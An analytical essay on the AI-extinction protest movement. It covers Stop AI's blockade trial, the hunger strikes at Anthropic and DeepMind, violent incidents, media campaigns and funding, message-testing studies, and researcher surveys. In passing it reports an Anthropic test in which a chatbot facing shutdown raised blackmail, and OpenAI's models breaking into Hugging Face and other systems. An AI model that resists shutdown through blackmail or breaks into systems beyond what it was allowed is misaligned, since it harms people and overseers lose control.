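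The court sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, of which she had to serve seven after credit for time in custody. She also had to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters and pay fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service. She began her term on 14 August 2026, aged 69. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) reported that she was believed to be the first person jailed for an anti-AI protest. Reichstadter had already spent time in jail while awaiting trial, so it is safer to call Kaufmyn the first person sentenced to jail for one.

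The district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, said the verdict rejected "the notion that protesters can endanger public safety as a means to an end". Tim Redmond, a veteran San Francisco journalist, replied in *A week of budget protests* (48 Hills, 2026) that Kaufmyn had blocked a doorway and threatened nobody's safety. He worried that the same reasoning would let prosecutors pursue any protester.

Redmond is more convincing on this point. Chained doors could trap people in a fire, but the offices were closed and Jenkins did not claim that anyone had been in danger. Jenkins would have had a stronger argument if she had relied on the officers' offer of a place on the sidewalk. Kaufmyn could have made the same protest legally a few feet away, so her conviction doesn't stop anyone from criticising OpenAI outside its offices.

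Max Tegmark, one of her defenders, found it farcical that she should go to jail at 69 while chief executives who warn that their products could cause extinction do not. Markus Holdo, a political scientist at Lund University, made a broader case in *Can AI tolerate a disruptive democracy?* (2026). He argued that citizens may have a responsibility to disrupt, drawing on the political theorist Clarissa Hayward's view that disruption forces people to face what they would prefer to ignore.

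By that test, the jail term did more than the blockade or the trial. Gazetteer SF was the only invited news outlet that came to the group's press conference, which about 20 members attended. Once Kaufmyn was in jail, Democracy Now! broadcast a statement from her, and supporters were calling her the "Rosa Parks of AI risk", according to Note's *The first anti-AI protester to be jailed has a message*. Jenkins's decision to prosecute had given Stop AI far more publicity than it could get on its own.

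Kaufmyn's public statements were less focused than the necessity defence. In her jail statement, she blamed AI for surveillance, job losses, suicides and mass shootings as well as for endangering humanity. She had also concluded that company executives were the wrong target. Stop AI was already moving its demonstrations to City Hall because, as she told Gazetteer SF, legislators are "the ones that need to stop those companies".

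Others have since risked arrest. On 10 August 2026, four days before Kaufmyn's term began, about 13 students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours before they were removed (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*). Police made four more arrests at Anthropic in November. No AI researcher has been identified in either group, though students are hard to classify and most of the names are not widely known.

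### The hunger strikes

Reichstadter began his hunger strike outside Anthropic in September 2025. He wanted Dario Amodei to meet him, acknowledge the existential risk from AI and call for an end to its development. Amodei never replied, and Reichstadter stopped after 30 days because, he said, his "body was beginning to shut down".

Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet fasted outside Google DeepMind in London during the same period. Trazzi told Dazed that he had asked Demis Hassabis for a conditional pause because he wanted a request that would improve the world but that Hassabis might agree to within a couple of weeks. He also wrote that a close colleague of Hassabis had passed on his letter.

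The hunger strikes drew coverage from several technology and business publications, but neither company responded, according to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026). Trazzi may have contributed to Hassabis's later openness to a conditional pause, but four months had passed by then and many other people were asking for one.

Elliot Callender, 22, started his fast outside Anthropic on 23 November 2026. Earlier that month, the company had told investors that its technology had passed a threshold at which it would need precautions against recursive self-improvement. Davis reported that Callender wanted the company to end recursive self-improvement, stop training AI altogether, andспend at least 80 percent of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty.

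Those demands would mean the end of Anthropic as a business, but Callender promised to stop if any one of his eight conditions was met, according to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026). One of the easier conditions to meet was a notice on Anthropic's products headed "AI might kill everyone". It would describe the Hugging Face attack and instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals may seek the same means, such as resources or protection from being switched off.

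Anthropic did not immediately respond to Davis's request for comment. A second person joined Callender on the second day, and several others sat with him at a table of empty plates on Thanksgiving. Pho reported that Callender was on his tenth day on 2 December and planned to take his demands to OpenAI next.

None of these hunger strikers is known as a working AI researcher.

### Is a hunger strike a reasonable response?

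The sharpest criticism of the hunger strikes came from people who share the strikers' fear of AI. In online discussions of the 2025 strikes, some of them said the strikers were risking their lives without a sound explanation of how this would change the companies' behavior. They wanted the AI safety community to assume that anyone ready to die for the cause has probably made a mistake, especially when others with the same values disagree with the plan.

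A commenter on *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that a fast would mostly impress people who already agreed with it, and that the attention could encourage others to harm themselves for the same reward. The commenter reported the post to the forum's moderators so that fewer people would see it. Someone else replied that forum members were much too quick to conclude that hunger strikes don't work.

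The fear of imitation was reasonable. Trazzi fasted in support of Reichstadter, and a year later Callender and his companions sat outside the same building where Reichstadter had sat. When Dazed asked Trazzi whether more people might put their bodies or their freedom at risk, he answered, "That's the goal." The two sides disagree about whether imitation is a danger or a success, and the answer depends on whether the strikes accomplish anything.

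Supporters argue that people who say AI might kill everyone within a few years look insincere if they then go about their normal lives. Kaufmyn made the same argument for blockades when she asked KQED's audience what they would do if they believed, as she did, that there was a credible risk of extinction within one to three years.

A hunger strike is good evidence of sincerity, because people are unlikely to go without food for 30 days to promote a product. This matters because outsiders often dismiss warnings about AI as hype. But a hunger strike is not evidence that the striker is right about AI. Researchers who sign a letter have relevant knowledge but give up very little. A hunger strike by a leading researcher would combine expertise with strong evidence of sincerity, which may be why the absence of one is so noticeable.

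The consistency argument also doesn't determine what to do. An emergency is a reason to do whatever works best, which may be something dull. Weighing one life against everybody's is a poor way to decide, though some people try it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fast carries a 1 percent risk of death and that extinction would kill eight billion people. On a simple count of lives, the fast would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of extinction by little more than one part in a trillion. Nobody could detect an effect that small or tell whether it was a reduction at all. If the fast made campaigners look unstable and raised the chance of extinction by the same amount, the same calculation would count against it. It is more useful to compare the fast with what else the striker could do in that month while healthy.

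Another difficulty is that a hunger striker's threat to a company becomes stronger as the striker becomes sicker, so the protest is most powerful when it is most dangerous. In *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*, Ferreira (2026) reported that Callender said it would be "bad press for Anthropic" if he had to continue for more than 40 days. The company also has a reason not to give in, because a concession to one hunger striker could lead to another strike.

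Some critics objected that a fast makes its target look like a villain if he refuses its demands. Others replied that all protest accuses somebody of doing wrong, and that causing human extinction would be a serious wrong. This is fair, but a fast makes the target seem responsible for the striker's health as well as for AI.

Employees may be a more promising audience than chief executives. Trazzi addressed DeepMind's staff as well as its management in *Hunger strike 2, this time in front of DeepMind*. Callender said he had talked to several Anthropic employees and that they were sympathetic, according to InternetUA's *Активіст третій день голодує біля Anthropic, вимагаючи попередити про ризики ШІ* (2026), a second-hand report. This is only his impression from some conversations on the pavement. Evan Hubinger and others at Anthropic had voiced alarm months before the strike, so it is difficult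 to say what the strike added.

### Why so few researchers?

Researchers who stay away rarely explain why, so their reasons mostly have to be inferred. The obvious one is employment, since a company is unlikely to keep employing someone who chains its doors shut. A conviction could also cause trouble for a researcher on a visa. Kaufmyn, who was retired, told Gazetteer SF that she was "not worried at all" about the possible sentence.

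But this can't explain everything. Krueger runs an organisation that favours public pressure, and Russell is an eminent professor who was willing to testify for the defence. Neither risks his living the way an OpenAI employee would, and neither is known to have joined a blockade. Both gave Kaufmyn a researcher's authority, which she couldn't supply herself. They may reasonably think they help more by testifying than by going to jail.

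Temperament probably plays a part too. If Holly Elmore is right that people who understand AI safety tend to dislike ordinary protests, they will dislike sitting in front of a chained door even more. Doubts about effectiveness are easier to document, because people in and around the AI safety community expressed them at length when the 2025 hunger strikes began.

Researchers inside the companies have another reason to hold back if they believe they can make AI safer from there. Someone who thinks a year of alignment research could reduce the risk would be giving up a lot for a month of protest. Callender accepted the same logic. One of his conditions for ending his strike was that other work, such as "cognition enhancement" (presumably making people more intelligent), became a better use of his time. Many researchers have made that comparison before any protest and chosen their research instead.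 The argument's weakness is that it can justify staying in any job indefinitely, which was Jacob Coxon's complaint about his colleagues.

Researchers may also be absent from Stop AI's protests because they lack friends in the group. People usually join risky protests alongside friends. Stop AI consists mostly of a small group who once shared a house in West Oakland, and few researchers are likely to have had friends there. With so few participants, the absence of researchers is weaker evidence of their convictions than it would be if thousands of people were blocking doors.

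### When someone threatens violence

PauseAI forbids its members to break the law, while Stop AI accepts law-breaking but forbids violence. Reichstadter and Kirchner had been involved in PauseAI before they founded Stop AI in 2024. Elmore told Goldman that she "kicked them out" because they wanted to use illegal tactics.

In November 2025 Kirchner reportedly suggested abandoning non-violence during an argument with Matthew Hall, one of Stop AI's leaders, and allegedly assaulted him. Stop AI later said it had removed Kirchner from the group. Kirchner was due to appear with Kaufmyn and Reichstadter at a press conference outside the courthouse on the morning of 21 November, according to Techdirt. He had posted before dawn that he was no longer part of Stop AI, and members found his home unlocked with no sign of him. He missed a court hearing that day, and a judge issued a warrant for his arrest.

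Callers told police that Kirchner, then 27, had threatened to go to OpenAI's offices and "murder people". OpenAI told its staff to shelter in place. Stop AI said publicly that it feared he might get a weapon and use it against AI company employees. It knew of no specific threat but warned the major AI companies' security teams, according to a statement reproduced in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*. PauseAI US condemned violence and threats of violence. No attack followed, and Kirchner was still missing in July 2026. At the press conference before her trial, Kaufmyn begged him over the livestream to get in touch.

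Stop AI also said it removed Reichstadter in 2025. The separation can't have been complete, because he spoke at Kaufmyn's press conference in 2026 and Gazetteer SF described him as affiliated with the group.

In a more serious incident on 10 April 2026, someone tried to firebomb Altman's home in San Francisco. The authorities suspected Daniel Moreno-Gama, aged 20. He also allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to smash the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building. No court had tried these accusations when Goldman described the case on 15 April, and Moreno-Gama is entitled to the presumption of innocence.

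Moreno-Gama had joined PauseAI's public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. In one, from December 2025, he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." PauseAI said none of the messages contained an explicit call to violence. PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. Elmore said the server was open to people worldwide and separate from the channels her American organisation used. On this evidence he was a visitor to a public forum, and his connection to PauseAI was much weaker than Kirchner's to the group Kirchner co-founded.

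Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter critical of the movement, told Goldman that the organisations still bear some responsibility. She argued that constant talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even if nobody recommends violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing groups that want regulation or a pause with people who want to destroy technology by force. He thought it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of groups seeking regulation or a pause, and that ignoring their concerns could breed resentment.

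Weiss-Blatt's worry deserves more than a denial, because the argument that conduct should match the emergency has no obvious stopping point. Someone who accepts it could conclude that a hunger strike is too mild. Campaigners therefore need a reason for non-violence that doesn't depend on how large they think the danger is. Elmore offered one when she described her work as "democratic change through democratic means". But the risk that a listener will turn violent doesn't make a warning false, and researchers who sincerely believe a catastrophe is coming can't be expected to keep quiet about it.

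Stop AI's Valerie Sizemore told Goldman that non-violent organising matters even more because it gives people "something other than violence to do". That may be true of some people, but organising evidently did not settle Kirchner's doubts about non-violence. Moreno-Gama had also introduced himself on Stop AI's public forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. The group firmly said yes, and he stopped posting there several months before the attack. The rule kept talk of violence off the forum, but it also meant that nobody in the group was still talking to him.

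## How do researchers campaign through the media?

Most people learn of a march or a hunger strike from the news, and many researchers go straight to the media instead of protesting. Their warnings usually pass through four steps and can lose accuracy at each one. A researcher gets a result or makes a forecast, somebody puts it in simpler words, a programme or website carries it, and somebody asks the audience to act.

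Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about a test at Anthropic in which a chatbot facing shutdown raised the possibility of blackmailing someone to prevent it. The video flopped. Spartz then found a detail deep in Anthropic's paper and changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", and the video reached 10 million views, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. He had a basis for the word in the research, but people who see only the title can't tell that nobody died in the experiment.

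### Forecasts and scenarios

Geoffrey Hinton's best-known forecast is a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity. The figure is an expert's judgement rather than an experimental result, and it can't be checked against past cases because the event has never happened. Senator Bernie Sanders cited a public discussion with Hinton in *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, and on 29 April 2026 he held a panel on the subject in Washington. All four panellists agreed that warnings like Hinton's were not overstated, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat*. Max Tegmark thought the risk was probably "a lot higher than 20%", but he was talking about the collapse of civilisation if AI development goes unregulated. Hinton's forecast is about extinction and doesn't carry that condition, though a listener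 would naturally compare the two numbers directly.

Campaigners can also choose which survey figures to quote without saying anything false. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that 1,321 AI researchers answered a question in 2023 about the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 5 percent, but a minority of very worried respondents raised the mean to 16.2 percent. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the field's main American scientific society, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions assumed a doomer's perspective.

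The AI Futures Project, the non-profit where Daniel Kokotajlo works, writes its forecasts as stories. Its 2025 scenario *AI 2027* describes a race to superintelligence in detail, and Vice President JD Vance read it. The detail makes the story easier to imagine but less likely to come true as written. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80 percent chance of following from the last, the chance of all ten happening is about 11 percent. A scenario can still be useful if it gets the general direction right, but readers may remember the plot and the date instead.

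In July 2026 the group published "AI 2040". According to Axios' *First look*, "AI 2040" has six authors and recommends delaying superintelligence until 2040 through a "verified slowdown" agreed by the United States, China and other major powers. Companies would publish everything except their models' weights, the learned numbers that make a model work. The group hopes for the 2040 date and has not pushed its forecast back by 13 years. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was worth recommending what would be good even if the audience probably won't listen.

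### Simpler words

Jeffrey Ladish worked on security at Anthropic until 2022 and later founded Palisade Research to study how AI can evade human control. After a couple of years he decided that there was plenty of such research but that the field lacked people who could explain it. He practised explaining it to strangers in bars, airports and taxis. He told an audience of content creators in Berkeley that terms such as "recursive self-improvement" meant nothing to these strangers, but that when he said "I think we might all die", people asked him to go on.

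This sentence works as an opening line because the listener can ask how likely it is and why, which people who see it in an online clip can't do. The word "might" also covers any probability from Hinton's odds to near-certainty.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI gave their 2025 book an unhedged title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes a dispute over whether to be this blunt. Moderates think cautious language keeps academics, companies and governments willing to talk, while MIRI thinks the public is tired of hedged messages and would respond to a clear one. Both sides also sincerely believe what they say about the danger.

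### How far the warnings travelled

The figures in the table come from The Philadelphia Inquirer and, for the three resignations, from Fortune (2026).

| Item | Views |
|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon's resignation post, September 2026 | Over 100 million within days |
| Spartz's retitled "murder" video | 10 million |
| Jan Leike's resignation post, OpenAI, May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Trailer for the film *The AI Doc* | 5.8 million |
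| SciShow episode sponsored by ControlAI | 1.8 million |
| Another paid YouTube collaboration by ControlAI | 1.6 million |
| Mrinank Sharma's resignation post, Anthropic, February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| All videos on ControlAI's own channel, 2025 and 2026 | Just over 8,000 |

Leike, who was more senior than Coxon, made nearly the same complaint, according to Fortune, so the difference in their reach had more to do with timing than with the argument. Reach also depends heavily on where a message appears. By ControlAI's figures, one paid collaboration drew about 200 times as many views as everything on its own channel.

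Views are a poor measure of attention, though. *The AI Doc* opened in 786 American cinemas on 27 March 2026 and took $1.27 million in all, according to The Numbers' *The AI Doc* (2026). At about $12 a ticket, that is roughly 106,000 people, or one for every 55 views of the trailer, in which Ladish features prominently. (More people may have watched it at home later.)

Focus Features, the distributor, presented the film as the story of its co-director Daniel Roher, an expectant father who wants to understand the world his child will inherit. 25thframe's *The AI Doc* (2026) lists Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and the ethics researcher Emily Bender in the cast. Researchers who appear in a documentary reach people who would never read their papers, but the director decides which of their sentences to keep and who speaks next.

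Yudkowsky and Soares's book became a New York Times bestseller. MIRI's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies release day* (2025) lists a New York Times profile of Yudkowsky, an interview on the newspaper's technology podcast, an extract in The Atlantic and an appearance by Soares on Steve Bannon's *War Room*.

### What the audience is asked to support

David Krueger's campaign is the clearest case of a researcher starting from a demand. In *AI is not inevitable*, the essay in which he announced Evitable, he argued that the risk of humanity losing control of superhuman AI is large and not worth taking if there is any tolerable way to avoid it. He didn't claim that loss of control was certain. To avoid the risk, Evitable proposes removing advanced chips and chip factories, which Krueger thinks governments could verify because the supply chain is concentrated in few places. He compared this to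 limits on nuclear weapons and thought it might be easier, since superintelligence doesn't exist yet. He wrote that it might not be the best plan, but that he hadn't "heard a better one".

Evitable's core message is "AI is not inevitable, it is a political choice". It planned to spend early 2026 getting this message into the news, then to build coalitions, and finally to turn the November midterm elections into a yes-or-no "referendum" on frontier AI development. A yes-or-no question is easy to campaign on, but it doesn't distinguish a six-month pause from dismantling the chip industry. Evitable listed misleading people among the ways it could do harm, and promised careful fact-checking and no hyperbole.

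In Democracy Now!'s *Amid Growing Fears of Rogue AI* (6 August 2026), Krueger urged governments to "bring this to a grinding halt." AI companies had admitted that their models had broken into other systems, which he said was to be expected from such primitive methods of control. "We just don't know how to build it safely," he said. "End of story." His essay also argued mainly from this uncertainty, but viewers heard his conclusion without his admission that a better plan might exist.

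Krueger had also sat on Sanders's April panel, and in *On today's panel with Bernie Sanders* he said he was delighted to hear a senator speak clearly and publicly about extinction. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna (2026) criticized the panel in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, calling it the latest stop on the senator's "descent into doomerism".

On 3 September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator has set safety rules, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a statement from the senator's office. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that he was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. By then he had talked with Hinton, made a viral video with Ladish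 and hosted Krueger and Tegmark, so researchers very probably shaped his view. His bill is milder than Krueger's plan because it includes nothing about destroying chips.

Campaigners sometimes use a person's warning to support a demand that person never made. On a campaign page, ControlAI lists Altman, Hassabis and Amodei among the experts who have warned about AI, then calls for a ban on creating superintelligence. All three signed the 2023 statement on extinction, but they run companies that are trying to build superintelligence. A hurried reader could easily mistake them for supporters of the ban.

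### Who pays

For about a decade, rich technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars persuading elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. Some of the money now goes to popular media. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects through a digital media programme it started in 2025, and the application form mentions a budget of $100,000 a month. The Berkeley event where Ladish spoke marked the end of the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme that required established creators to devote 60 percent of their output to AI's effects on society, such as job losses or catastrophe.

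Evitable began with its founder's own money and $40,000 in tentative commitments from private donors, and it expected grants from the Future of Life Institute and two other funds. One donor wrote on Evitable's funding page that many small gifts would make it harder to dismiss the group as a fake grassroots campaign.

David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, makes roughly that accusation, blaming a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. Political funds backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump add that the campaigners want regulation that would favour Anthropic, which took early investment from two of the movement's biggest donors. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, has blamed the campaigners' rhetoric for the firebomb thrown at Altman's house.

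The campaigners reply that they are informing people. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, spoke of a "massive awareness gap" and said people now get much of their information from online creators. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute pointed to the range of people who endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, from Bannon to Sanders, who would have been hard to hire as a group. Kokotajlo denied that safety advocates raise the alarm to help AI companies, and said he worried that too many of them are "too cozy" with those companies.

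ControlAI's sponsorship of an episode of SciShow, Hank Green's science channel, gave it an audience of 1.8 million that it could not have reached by itself. The money evidently didn't change Green's opinion, since he still says he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us".

Sacks's charge is too strong, because paying to spread a belief doesn't make it insincere, and his own side also pays for political advertising. But it is partly fair, because viewers who see the same warning on several channels may think several people reached it independently, when one institute could have funded them all. Clear labels on sponsored videos would help. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI & Digital Policy, which works on fairness and accountability, objects instead that the money on both sides has polarised policymakers just when AI's effect on civil rights needs more of their attention.

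### Does talk of extinction put people off?

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that it does. Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who now focus on AI safety, so they share the campaigners' fear but criticise their method. The paper gives three psychological reasons: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for all three comes from subjects other than AI.

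They also tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages each on children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each asking which of four randomly chosen messages would be most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Jobs scored highest, children also did well, and existential risk came last.

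This method ranks messages well but can't show whether any of them works. Even someone who would sign a petition after reading any of the 18 messages has to pick the least persuasive from each set of four, and nobody in the study signed anything. Three messages are also too few to represent a theme reliably. One odd line about an AI therapist lowered the average for the whole mental health theme. The abstract overstates the main result by calling existential risk the worst theme in every demographic group, when it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

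The basic finding does fit other evidence. In a mid-2026 poll of 3,008 American voters, 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Convincing more people of the danger may do little if so many who already believe in it have other priorities.

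Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about AI's effects on jobs and children will lead to rules such as safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability, which would also guard against catastrophe. They acknowledge that politicians might stop at age limits for chatbots. The plan is also more useful to campaigners who want audits than to those who want a ban on superintelligence, since a parent worried about chatbots has no particular reason to support a ban.

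Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested extinction messages in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Some participants read five headlines about existential risk, others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read none. The extinction headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. A rise of 0.31 on a ten-point scale was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests.

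These effects are small, but they run counter to the death-avoidance theory. If people dismissed extinction messages in self-defence, their ratings should have stayed flat or fallen. The results also count against the distraction argument, at least as a claim about public opinion, because concern about present harms remained higher than concern about extinction. In the second experiment, ratings of how serious present harms would be did fall by 0.42 on a ten-point scale, as the distraction argument would predict. But the drop narrowly missed significance after correction, and the third experiment didn't reproduce it. Testing headlines in a survey can't show whether extinction talk diverts research money or regulators' time.

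Campaigners constantly appeal to authority, but such appeals did badly in an informal poll. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes showing people one of ten arguments for AI risk, or a dummy argument about AI making music. In the main round of 500, estimates of the risk rose by only about 1.3 percent on average, and 65 percent of people didn't change theirs. The argument from expert opinion did worst. A commenter suggested this was because it quoted experts as giving extinction a chance of perhaps 5 percent, when the respondents' average was already 24 percent. Campaigners in a public debate will nearly always face counterarguments. When the organisers listed counterarguments below each argument in an earlier round, three times as many people lowered their estimates as raised them.

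The blunt message did better in person. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, and Soares surveyed the audience at a Harvard event in March 2026, where Soares summarised his book for 13 minutes and Kestin then put objections to him. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the median estimate of the risk rose from about 50 to about 70 percent. However, people chose from wide bands, which can exaggerate a shift in the median, and the average rose by only 6 percentage points. Newcomers' estimates rose most, by 12 points, while none of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate and two lowered it. The survey had no control group, the audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with that title, and Soares was studying the effect of his own speech.

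Noah Wilson's pilot provides even weaker evidence. In it, 79 percent of 100 readers said a short text had made them more concerned. The pilot also had no control group, and 20 of the readers were his friends and relatives.

Campaigners could try to make the danger feel personal. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes an AI system that helps people write a story about their own lives under a different policy. The system was tested on two subjects other than AI risk. Compared with reading an ordinary description, it made risks feel closer by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellite cybersecurity. Attitudes to policy moved by 0.16 for science funding and 0.54 for satellite cybersecurity, even though the gains in closeness were similar.

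A real incident may persuade people more than any of these techniques. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers focus groups that rated a script as they heard it. In July the script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, which convinced liberals fairly well but left conservatives unmoved. In August the researchers replaced those warnings with an account of an attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the attack, many were horrified, and future dangers they might have dismissed as scaremongering now seemed plausible. The August script also differed in other ways, including an admission that the subject sounds like science fiction, so the attack may not account for the whole effect. The most persuasive order was jobs, data centres and harm to children first, then the Hugging Face attack, then the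 threat to humanity.

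## Do the campaigners speak for AI researchers in general?

Campaigners who appear in the media often talk as if their whole profession agreed with them, as Max Tegmark did when he said that experts want superintelligence banned. An opinion piece on Common Dreams, a progressive news site, cited the "one-in-six chance of doom the average researcher assigns". Critics of the campaigners cite a smaller number. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) bases its headline on a survey of more than 4,000 researchers.

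Both numbers come from real surveys but are described incorrectly. One in six is the mean answer to the 2023 survey, but the median was only one in twenty. The 3 percent are those who named existential risk as their greatest worry. The other 97 percent may worry about it too, but less than they worry about something else.

### Four surveys and their questions

| Survey | Who received it | Replies | Question | Result |
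|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | Authors from six leading AI conferences and journals | 2,778, about 15% | Chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| University College London (UCL), summer 2024 | 99,516 authors of AI papers | 4,260 analysed, about 4% | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | Existential risk 3.4%; alignment and control 4.0% |
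| Severin Field, 2025 | AI experts | 111, about 10% | Should technical AI researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? | 78% agreed |
| Survey in the news in November 2026 | AI researchers | Unknown | Preferred pace of frontier development | More than half for slowing or stopping |

AI Impacts is a Berkeley research group that focuses on existential risk. Its survey is now mainly of historical interest, because AI has changed so much since 2023, but it shows how much wording matters. Respondents received different versions of the extinction question, and the median doubled to 10 percent in the version that specified people's inability to control AI as the cause. It should have been no higher, since losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Presumably the extra words made the danger easier to picture.

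In some of the other questions, respondents had to assume that somebody will eventually build a machine that outperforms people at every task. Thomas Dietterich told Scientific American that almost any answer to these questions could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. Headlines were also slanted. Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024) reported that most respondents put the risk at 5 percent or more. The median was exactly 5 percent, so it was equally true that at least half put it at 5 percent or less.

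The UCL survey reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) set out to avoid forecasts. The team collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted AI papers to an online archive since 2020 and emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random. Of these, 7,595 started the questionnaire and 5,318 finished it, and the team analysed 4,260 responses. The published response rate of 7.6 percent includes everyone who started, but the analysed responses came from 4.3 percent of those invited.

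Intelligibberish misleadingly called the respondents "the people actually building the systems". Seventy-seven percent worked in universities or research organisations, and the sample included scientists from other fields who use AI as a tool and social scientists who study it. Few can have had access to an unreleased frontier model. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) pointed out that the survey predated reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The survey also took place two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Because the paper appeared in March 2026, its results are easy to mistake for recent opinion.

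Field's survey was much smaller. According to Intelligibberish, 78 percent of his respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, one reason to expect an AI might resist being switched off. Researchers could agree with the statement about catastrophic risks whether they put the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand or expected everyone to die.

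The newest result looks the most favourable to the campaigners. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. But the underlying study is hard to trace, and until its sample, response rate and wording are clear, the result is little more than a reason to look for better evidence. "Slowing or stopping" also groups people who want a few extra months of testing with people who want a ban. Polls of the general public show how much wording can matter. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compared five differently worded national polls from 2026, in which between 55 and 77 percent said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down.

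### How one researcher can give all these answers

A researcher could give the common answer in each of these surveys without contradicting herself. She might think that AI-generated misinformation is already harming elections and will certainly get worse, that there is a 5 percent chance AI eventually causes human extinction, and that the leading companies should slow down. She would name misinformation as her greatest worry, which puts her among the 97 percent, and her estimate of extinction risk would match the 2023 median. She would also be among Field's 78 percent, who agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe, and in the majority in the 2026 survey.

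An open question measures what comes to mind first. People tend to name dangers they have seen or think likely, and 8.8 percent of the UCL respondents named misinformation. A probability question measures a belief that respondents may never have put into numbers before. A policy question measures a preference, which depends on both what respondents hope to gain from AI and what they fear.

Researchers' beliefs about the danger of AI are a poor guide to the policies they prefer. Someone who expects AI to become extremely powerful has reason both to fear it more and to hope for more from it. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers who think artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable were more likely than those who don't to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5 percent versus 1 percent), and also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

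Many researchers seem to share this ambivalence. In a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao and colleagues, which the UCL paper describes, the largest group, at 40.9 percent, saw both high risks and high benefits, and only 20.6 percent were simply positive. In the UCL survey, 87 percent thought that AI's benefits at least balanced its risks, and 9 percent thought the risks were greater. These findings count against the claim that the profession as a whole is frightened. They don't rule out support for a slowdown, since people who expect large benefits may be willing to wait for them if waiting is safer.

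Probability questions are ambiguous in another way, as campaigners themselves have pointed out, because people can give the same high number for different reasons. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, distinguishes someone who thinks the world mostly can't prevent a catastrophe from someone who thinks it can but won't. These two people would give a government quite different advice.

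### What the 3 percent leaves out

The UCL figure also depends on how the team sorted the answers. Ananya Karanam read thousands of them and assigned most of the labels by hand. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, she acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the categories and that the 3 percent figure "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about the control or alignment of future AI.

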